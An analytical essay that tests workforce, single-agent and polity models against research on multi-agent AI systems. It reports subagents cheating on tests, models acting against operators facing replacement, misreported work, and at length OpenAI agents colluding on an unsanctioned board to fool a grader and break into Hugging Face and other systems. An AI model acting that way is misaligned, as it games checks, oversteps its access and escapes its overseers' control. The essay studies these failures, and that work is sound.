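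### The principal–agent problem without wages

Economists call this conflict the principal–agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who has different aims and knows things that the principal does not. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate it with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, but the owner cannot see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage the miner takes it easy, and the mine's expected profit is $1,000 before the wage. A bonus B for a good find makes hard work worthwhile if

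(p₁ − p₀) × B ≥ c,

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a good find with and without hard work, and c is what the effort costs the miner. A bonus of $100 therefore works if c is no more than about $33. It raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433, even after paying for the bonus.

The problem has two parts, hidden information and separate interests. Hidden information clearly exists between an orchestrator and its subagents. Rauba and colleagues give three sources of it: the text that only the subagent has read, weights that are very hard to interpret, and reasoning that the subagent leaves out of its report. An orchestrator has an advantage over the mine owner, because the harness can record everything a subagent reads and writes. But reading the full record would fill the context window that delegation was meant to protect, so in practice the orchestrator can check only a small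 part of it.

Separate interests are harder to find. A subagent has no wage or career, and it has no life outside the task, so a long search doesn't take time away from anything else. In the formula, c therefore has no obvious value, and there is nothing a subagent could be paid as a bonus.

Training can substitute for pay. A model rewarded for short runs may learn to give up early, and one rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat. The habit remains when the model is at work and nobody is scoring it. Vaid's agents cheated even though passing a faulty test earned them nothing they could keep. The developer has in effect already set the agent's incentives before an orchestrator uses it, and the orchestrator can change only the instructions and the supervision.

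Rauba and colleagues think the conflict goes deeper, citing experiments in which models facing replacement acted against their operators. They conclude that agents can acquire goals such as self-preservation. The experiments are a good reason to test models before putting them in charge of anything important. But they set up a conflict between the model and its operators, which a subagent comparing price lists rarely faces.

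A group can also fail its principal when no member has separate aims. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and others, compared single agents with organisations of managers, specialists and interns on 12 tasks. The tasks set business goals against ethics, such as raising a regional bank's profits without discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published standards for the model less closely. Human raters scored the ethics of the consultancy proposals from 0 to 1, giving the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

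Nobody had told the agents to ignore ethics. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider constraints that were missing from their instructions. Agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored them and then left them out of later emails. In this way, a firm can do something that few of its employees would have proposed.

The effect depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the organisations' disadvantage on ethics fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients, but it did not shrink in a task about recommending news articles. OpenAI's models showed a difference in only some scenarios.

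### Do AI managers improve the work?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an AI manager over an AI worker in a real business. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and at first lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then made Claudius report to a new agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week.

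Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash usually agreed. It refused more than 100 requests and granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up an item's full price. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

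The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic had also given Claudius newer models and better tools, and suspects that the profit may have come in spite of Cash, the chief executive. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more. So did adding a separate agent for clothing and other merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic thinks Cash failed because manager and worker ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

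In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) tested whether a more capable manager does better. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only read and write text, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini did all the work on the code. The table shows how many of 200 real software problems each arrangement solved.

| Arrangement | Solved |
| :- | :- |
| Sonnet plans, directs and reviews GPT-5-mini | 62% |
| Sonnet alone | 60% |
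| Sonnet only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

The managed worker did about as well as Sonnet alone while using less than a quarter as many Sonnet tokens. Nearly all the benefit came from directing the work rather than reviewing it. When GPT-5-mini managed another copy of itself, the pair solved 21 of 50 problems, while one copy alone solved 22. A difference of one problem means little, but the manager clearly didn't help.

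Liu had to restrict the manager tightly. In one early run it produced 317 tasks for a single problem and crashed the system, so Liu set a limit of three at a time. Managers that could open the files tended to report, wrongly, that someone had already fixed the fault. Liu blames training, in which models learn to do whole jobs themselves rather than delegate them.

Letting a manager agent send work back can make the work worse. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write business reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order up to two revisions, and one from a team whose manager could only comment. Everything else was the same. The teams whose manager could order revisions used 51.5% more tokens in total. Their reports scored slightly lower for usefulness, at 4.62 out of 5 against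 4.72, and contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

The first drafts were equally good, so the harm came from the revisions. Since workers faced no penalty for ignoring an order, the writer seems to have become more cautious just because someone in authority had criticised the draft. AI models scored the reports, and the differences are small. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't show it, because both kinds of team got the checkable facts about the laptops mostly right.

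Managers may also have limited influence over how often their workers cooperate. In a game from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), workers running on Claude or Grok cooperated 100% of the time under any manager, and Qwen workers did so 91% to 95% of the time. But the manager did affect how much workers gave. Claude workers contributed about 20 units each under a Claude or Grok manager and 10 under a Qwen manager.

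Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent that directs subagents for purchasing, customers and deliveries. One of the company's agents received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that a human employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts before the company told Luna to look up its own rules. At a café in Stockholm, the AI manager's token costs match or exceed revenue on many days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

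### Applying the six tests

The workforce model fits best when it describes goals and information. Operators supply the goals, and the orchestrator gets subagents' information mainly through handoffs. The model also explains why narrow instructions cause damage, both in Shen and colleagues' organisations and in Claude Research.

The workforce model fits conflicts of interest if we drop its usual explanation for them. Agents skimp and cheat as employees sometimes do, but they have no pay or leisure at stake. They do it because of habits from training or hints in their context. A manager who treats this as a problem of motivation will try the wrong remedies. For example, Seymour Cash's sales targets and encouraging messages helped the shop less than a checklist did.

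Superiors get their authority from their position and usually settle disputes, as the model predicts, though Claudius was easily confused about who its superior was. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one of them persuaded Claudius that a large bloc had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir himself was the chief executive, and the people running the project had to give Cash the job.

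The workforce model fits worst in its assumption that failures are independent. A firm asks a second person to approve a contract because that person may know something the first does not. When an Anthropic engineer proposed agreeing a price in advance for a large January purchase of onions, neither Claudius nor Cash saw a problem, and Cash drew up the terms. Another member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract.

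## Does the single-agent model fit?

Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so perhaps they are better understood as one agent than as a boss and an employee. The evidence is much better for the modest form of this idea, in which subagents are a way for one agent to manage its limited context, than for the strong form, in which copies share values and act as one even without an orchestrator.

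### Subagents as subroutines

A subroutine is a piece of code that a program calls when it needs a particular result, such as the tax on an invoice. It works in its own memory and returns the answer, and the computer then discards the working. People think of a subroutine as part of the program rather than as its colleague. A subagent that reads thirty files, reports half a page and disappears does much the same for an orchestrator.

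Lin suspects that Cursor's system can grow so large more because of this "context efficiency" than because its agents work in parallel. Lin pictures a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and the pieces of work as leaves. A single agent has to visit every leaf while keeping the goal and its place in the tree in its context window. Lin thinks this is why agents that work alone for a long time drift, either forgetting the goal while they concentrate on the detail or doing the detail badly while they keep the goal in mind. In Cursor's system, a planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow job.

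If Lin is right, subagents that take turns should provide most of the benefit. The closest thing to a test is Rašić's browser, which became good enough for reading websites even though only one agent worked on it at a time. Cursor's SQLite runs also suggest that the volume of parallel activity matters little, since the Grok agents did far better when they made a seventieth as many commits.

But Cursor reports no run with one worker at a time, and only such a run would distinguish between the two explanations. Parallel work does save time. If 300 agents working full time could build a browser in a week, one agent would need nearly six years to do the same work.

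The comparison with subroutines is weakest on reliability. The tax subroutine always gives the same answer for the same invoice, but a subagent has to interpret its instructions and may misread them or cheat. Lin compares the whole system to a compiler, which translates a program step by step, but adds that a compiler preserves the program's meaning at every step, while each step in a swarm does so only with some probability. An orchestrator therefore has to check its subagents' work, even if they are only extra memory for it.

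### Shulman's superorganisms

The strong form is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Anyone with one such emulation could run a million copies of it. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

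If an emulated accountant works best at nine in the morning after a good night's sleep, a superorganism could save her in that state, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Because both practices involve deleting copies, emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape.

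Some copies might accept deletion because they don't regard it as death. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's view, what matters in survival is that someone's memories and character continue, and another copy made the night before has nearly all of them. Deletion would then be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

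Other copies might think that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may die for a country, because the remaining copies would carry on their projects. Deletion would also protect those projects, because experience could change the loyalties that all the copies start with. If each copy works only briefly before a fresh one from the same saved state replaces it, its loyalties have no time to change. The group could test the saved state exhaustively and then trust any number of copies made from it.

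Shulman expects competition to spread these attitudes. Cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of running an emulation, and emulations that insisted on surviving would be less productive and unable to pay for their computers. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal mind, and use them to enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman made the argument about intelligent software in general.

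Some of this already happens. A fork in Claude Code is a copy made from a saved state, and developers replace long-running agents with fresh ones to get better work. Fresh starts also seem to limit drift, as Shulman expected. In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating mostly faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

However, nothing suggests that a subagent that stops after reporting wanted to continue, so stopping is not a sacrifice. Shulman starts from human minds, which have aims of their own, and asks what would lead them to put the group first. It is less clear that copies of a language model have any lasting aims to share.

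### When is a group an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out when a group of people counts as an agent. According to List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A group has these if we cannot make good sense of its behaviour without assuming that it does. Economists explain firms this way, for example. Cooperation alone is not enough, so workers on strike are still individual agents who act together. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent if its overall behaviour makes the best sense as that of one agent.

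Such a group needs some organisation, because voting can leave it with inconsistent views. For example, three agents might have to decide whether to release a program, which they should do only if it is both correct and fast. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is correct but slow, and the third thinks it is fast but incorrect. A majority believes it is correct and a majority believes it is fast, but only one agent would release it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma, and argues that any group with avowed purposes will face it and must make its views consistent as a group. Cursor's reconciler does this for a group of agents by merging design documents that contradict each other.

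Claude Research probably counts as an agent by List's standard. Its saved plan contains the goal, its subagents' reports serve as beliefs, and it starts new searches to find what is still missing. Knowing the plan helps more in predicting what it will do next than knowing about any particular subagent. But Microsoft, one of List's examples, also counts as an agent, though its employees have separate lives, and a state can be an agent too. So a whole group can be regarded as an agent under any of the three models, and the strong form must also claim that the copies would want the same thing even if nobody organised them.

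### Instance, weights or character

That claim also depends on what we count as one AI. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees that share one root system. Someone can cut down one tree and leave the rest standing, but by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth.

With an AI, the individual could be the instance, which lasts for one conversation. It could also be the weights, which safety researchers usually mean when they worry about a model escaping from a data centre. Or it could be the character, such as Claude, a stable personality that training produces. One set of weights can support several characters, and Kulveit thinks developers could probably recreate a character on different weights by training another model to behave like it. Kulveit also lists the family of successive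 versions of a model and, more loosely, all of today's leading AI systems as a whole.

Whether the single-agent model fits matters for any plan to have AIs check or compete with one another. Kulveit suggests taking a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows what the other is about to do. Copies might cooperate in a similar way without exchanging messages. If an instance predicts that systems like itself will act a certain way, the prediction is also evidence about what it will do, and could become a reason to do it. Kulveit offers this as an aid to intuition, and guesses that experiments could already detect some of these abilities.

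Instances may get a common aim from being rewarded together rather than from sharing weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes training that rewards two instances of one model for their combined success on a maths problem, and training that rewards Claude and GPT as if they were a single player. Claude and GPT would then have a common incentive despite their different weights. Two copies of one model might learn to compete if developers scored them separately.

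### Sixteen copies and one compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published an experiment in which copies of one model had a good chance to act as a single agent. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C, with no orchestrator and no way to send one another messages.

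Each agent started in a fresh container (an isolated working environment) with no memory of earlier sessions. It read the notes in the shared project, chose what to do next and claimed the task by adding a small text file to a folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second agent choose a different one. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed its claim. The harness then started a new session.

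Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, but for one of them it relied on GCC, an established compiler, to produce a part that Claude could not make small enough. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The programs it compiled ran slowly, and by the end, adding new features to the compiler often broke old ones.

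Dividing the work was easy at first because each agent could take a different one of the hundreds of failing tests. Later each agent got a different small program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini used GCC for comparison so that the agents could again divide the work, fixing different bugs in different files. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it had narrowed down the source of the fault. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files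 together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

In the strong form, each copy can work out what the others will do. This makes coordination easy when they should all do the same thing, such as drive on the same side of the road, but it doesn't help when they need to do different things. If 16 agents choose at random among 16 bugs, they will cover about ten on average, but if they all reason alike and choose the most obvious bug, they will cover only one. Carlini's solution worked partly because it added randomness.

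Sixteen human programmers might well have hit the same bug, since one fault can stop a whole kernel from working. But they could have talked about it. The agents' identical weights were no substitute for talking, and a copy couldn't learn from them what the others had already done. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and Carlini had to assign one agent to merge the duplicates. Cursor's Grok agents similarly duplicated work by building three SQL packages.

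Much of the coordination came from Carlini, who spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The tests also seem to have shaped the compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM. Lattner compares the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and thinks several design choices look like attempts to pass tests rather than to build something general.

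### Why a copy is a weak reviewer

Copies of a model share blind spots even if they don't share knowledge, so their errors are correlated. But agents can also fail together because a task is hard for any agent, so a high rate of joint failure doesn't prove that they share blind spots.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code the model had left behind. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would be expected to have all ten models fail or all ten succeed. Much of this agreement must be due to some requests being harder than others.

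Difficulty explains less when models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

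A reviewer on the same weights is also a problem because models tend to be lenient towards their own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each model was overall and how plausible its mistakes were. At those odds, a model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because 79% of the time it made the same or a compatible mistake.

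Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves results with

gain = P(right | accepted) − P(right),

which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers that the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. A checker that accepts everything gains nothing. In a study of 37 models, the gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason. One family, Qwen3, already checked itself while solving the problem in 96% of its outputs, which left less for a second check to find.

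The strongest models also favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. An orchestrator with this bias might reject a good report, or accept a poor one because a copy of itself wrote it. But Hong compared the models' output with human work, so the study doesn't show whether another model would have judged better.

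### Do mixed reviewers solve the problem?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by one model with reviews by two different models. The test material was 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%.

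The improvement may be due as much to the second reviewer's quality as to its difference from the first. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a second review by the original model. Song's records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

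Reviewers on any model can be poor when they have only the code to go on. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, without saying who wrote it, and the models were right 53% of the time. Outside information was more useful. The ten models completed 51% of the chains on average when they worked without feedback. When a message told them that a request had failed, but not why, and they had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%.

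A copy can be a useful reviewer if it does something the first instance did not. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a copy can compare several attempts and investigate their differences, look for new evidence about a single claim, or follow a checklist written by people. Jin and colleagues had a model name a visible detail that would decide between two answers, then look for that detail without knowing which answer had come first. The weights were the same throughout, but the share of wrong answers the model accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the original answer.

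Same-model review should also improve as the models do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the five most serious findings in Claude Opus 5's reviews included 71.9% of the known bugs in a set of code changes, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6. Listing five possible bugs is easier than deciding whether a program is correct, which may be why these reviewers look so much better than Cuadron and Gupta's. Seymour Cash might have caught the illegal onion contract if its instructions had told it to look up the law before agreeing to any price in advance.

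### The two forms and the six tests

The modest form fits goals and authority well. The orchestrator has the goal, and each subagent tries to do the part the orchestrator asks of it. The strong form requires copies to pursue a common goal without instructions. Carlini's agents all worked on the compiler, but they had all been given the same prompt instructing them to. The strong form also implies that no instance needs authority, because all instances would make the same decisions. Yet Cursor's planners made rival designs, and in the Grok runs the planners were copies of one model.

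Both forms pass the test of interests. When Carlini's agents overwrote one another's fixes, none of them gained. A well-run workforce would also pass this test, so passing it is only weak evidence for the single-agent model.

A fork starts with all the information the original had, so it fits both forms for a while. Other subagents have only what they get from their instructions and tools, which fits the modest form. If the strong form is right, disputes should end once every copy has the same facts. Cursor's reconciler gives this some support, because agents could stop reversing one another's changes once they had a single design document. But the reconciler decided what the document would say, and nobody has tested whether the planners would have agreed on their own.

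The best support for the strong form is that agents' failures are not independent, but correlated errors are weak evidence of a common will. Two students who learn from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes in an exam without being one person or wanting the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues found correlated errors even between competitors' models, which hardly anyone would call a single agent.

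Many groups also mix models. *How to Count AIs* observes that even a "single" AI agent is often a collection of instances on several models. When Opus plans and Composer does the work, the members do not share weights, so there is no obvious individual for the strong form to describe. The modest form still applies, since an orchestrator can use a cheaper model as extra memory as well as it can use a copy of itself. The modest form is less convincing when subagents last longer. It is hard to think of one of Groth's threads as another agent's working memory, because each thread has its own history and its own copy of the code and can receive messages from other threads.

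## Does the polity model fit?

In every group described so far, a company or its customer decided how the agents would work together. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves during a test that should have kept them apart. Within days they had leaders, customs and rules, much as the polity model predicts. It is harder to tell whether they also had partly separate aims, which the model assumes.

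### A message board that nobody planned

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had an isolated environment, a budget and one task, and its score depended only on that task. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

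*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a board that other agents could read and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. They were mainly trying to fool the grader that would score their work, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to look for clues about that grader. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one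 internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Leaders without an appointment

On the morning of July 9, a second agent introduced itself. It had exactly the same task as the board's founder and far more budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research.

The successor decided to delegate and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it wrote about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The successor also made some long-running agents recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments.

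This resembles Cursor's tree of planners and workers, but Cursor's harness starts the workers and gives them their tasks, whereas agents on the board already had tasks and could ignore an assignment. The successor's advantages were a large budget, the founder's notes and a readiness to tell others what to do.

Success could also make an agent a leader. On July 11, the agent that made the main breakthrough in the attack quickly became one of the coordinators. It and several others assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work. The successor had sent about 20% of assignments on July 9, but its share fell to about 5% as these new coordinators became active. None of them seems to have fought the successor for control.

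The leaders were probably directing agents that already wanted to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the attack's busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 25 as having received an assignment or following a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most agents would have joined without an order.

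Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools had rated the most important coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, though this may also be because the attack had produced little that was useful against the grader. The remaining agents kept working, and by July 13 another agent was coordinating them.

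### Holds, vetoes and a countdown

The investigators sorted about 67,000 of the board's messages by type, leaving out files and automatic logs. More than half were for sharing information or ideas, and over a quarter were requests. Only about 6% concerned assignments, plans, holds or vetoes.

That small share included most of the rules, which agents needed mainly when their actions could conflict. Any number of agents can read the same post, but two agents that change the same file can ruin each other's work. An agent could therefore declare itself the owner of a file or project, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to stop a plan.

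In one case, a team had agreed that only the owner of a shared store would write to it. The owner's file disappeared and the owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" Another member had once waited for a while and then acted in an emergency, and the teammate followed that precedent. It announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed it. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over and said it would leave the file alone.

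The agents on the board had found a way to replace an absent owner without abandoning ownership. Cursor's early flat team had nothing similar for agents that failed while holding its lock.

Agents sometimes treated the same rules as a formality. One posted a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another responded angrily when someone overwrote its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause while their traffic blocked its queue. Neither account describes any penalty for breaking a hold, so the rules worked only as long as agents chose to follow them.

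Agents also used the rules to decide what was right. One wanted to send a polite email asking a dataset's owner for access but worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed. The group rejected the email as dishonest but carried on with the break-in. Another time, an agent stopped because it did not want to harm a real company's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the post as permission.

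Some customs spread by imitation. By July 9 the board's main listing was too long to read easily, so one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave replies, but none did. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own mailbox, which gradually filled. More mailboxes appeared over the following hours, and one agent decided to copy the convention after looking inside a new mailbox. The investigators counted about 19,500 messages in mailboxes by the end of July 13.

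The board could not prove who had written a post. On July 13 an agent admitted to accidentally posting under another agent's name and triggering an action that the other had not ordered. Within about half an hour, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. A signature shows that a message was signed with the same key as earlier messages, but not that the name originally belonged to the key's holder. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and they signed 429 messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave it no protection.

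### Gifts and sacrifices

The agents shared discoveries freely, usually with no benefit to their own tasks. They also ran experiments that could end their own runs, because some questions about the grader could not be answered without that risk. Several agents crashed or stopped this way. When one volunteer failed to report back, the others waited about ten minutes, decided the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

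This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman predicted among copies of one mind. But many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Some were near the end of their budgets, and others believed they had disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they had not obtained in the approved way.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task, and that an experiment would destroy this chance but raise the chances of n other agents by d each. If the agent gives another's success a weight w, where 1 would mean caring about it as much as its own, it should volunteer when

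w × n × d > p.

If the experiment raises 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, an agent with an even chance of passing should volunteer only if it gives each of them at least a sixth of the weight it gives itself. An agent with a 1% chance gives up much less by volunteering, so it should do so even if that weight is only one three-hundredth.

The recruiters seem to have understood this, since they looked for agents with small budgets and pressed those that thought they were disqualified. One such agent had promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should keep its promise. The agent admitted to itself that it did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not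 confirm that it ran the experiment.

Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance. Others urged it to make the sacrifice, and it agreed once it decided its own prospects were already close to zero. That estimate was wrong because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had found its answer. Agents that thought they were disqualified could still have passed.

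One agent put its own task first. It had proposed a kind of risky experiment that other agents then tried, and it prepared a more ambitious version to run when it submitted its own work. It then estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result, and it deleted the experiment minutes before it finished. The agent was weighing a benefit to itself as well as to the others, so its choice was not purely selfish, but a member devoted only to the group would have had less reason to delete the experiment.

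Bargaining was rare. The investigators found a few trades, such as one agent offering to run a monitoring process for another if the other did the same for it. They noticed no free-riding, in which an agent benefits from shared work without contributing, although agents did prefer projects that might also help with their own tasks. One agent considered keeping a method secret until it had what it wanted, partly because someone might close the gap the method relied on if many others used it.

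These agents bargained less and kept fewer secrets than a society with separate interests normally would, but they had little reason to do either. Their scores did not depend on one another, information was very easy to copy, and one general way of fooling the grader would have helped them all. People with quite different interests also cooperate under conditions this favourable.

### Had they learned to behave like a team?

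An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The security news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report, which lists persistence and multi-agent collaboration among the aims of the internal model's training. OpenAI now believes that the secret communication began when agents carried habits from that training into settings where they were not permitted to act on them.

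The board's history supports this. Agents had left messages for one another during training since May, and OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier board when it repaired the affected system in early July. The agents it launched on July 7 had no memory of that board, but they had built new ones by the following day. The tendency to build boards must have survived in the weights, since the earlier messages were no longer there for the new agents to read.

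Training may also explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers. A model that has learned to act as a subagent is used to receiving tasks from other agents, so it may have treated a confident message on the board as coming from an orchestrator. If so, the hierarchy partly consisted of agents acting as subagents without an orchestrator. OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now training them to reject unauthorised instructions.

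Some of the customs cannot have come from the weights. Mailboxes and signatures spread because agents saw others using them. A later group, which found the board after July 13, learned to sign its messages from those the first group had left. This transmission between generations looks like culture, though the generations were only days apart.

The evidence has large gaps. OpenAI and the investigators, METR and Redwood, agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The period formally under review began on June 26, but nearly all their data came from the week of July 7. Their remit excluded how training had produced the behaviour and the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which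 lasted until July 19.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. They also had little time to spend on its analysis of team structures. The fact that they noticed no free-riding is therefore only modest evidence that there was none.

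### The case for treating agents as a society

Well before this incident, researchers had argued that populations of agents need something like government. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. Besides miscoordination, it describes conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people do not want them to.

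By this classification, the board was mainly a case of collusion, with a lot of miscoordination. Agents overwrote one another's files even though they mostly wanted the same result. Conflict in the strict sense is hard to find, apart from a few agents that objected to the attack. OpenAI reports that some of them took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

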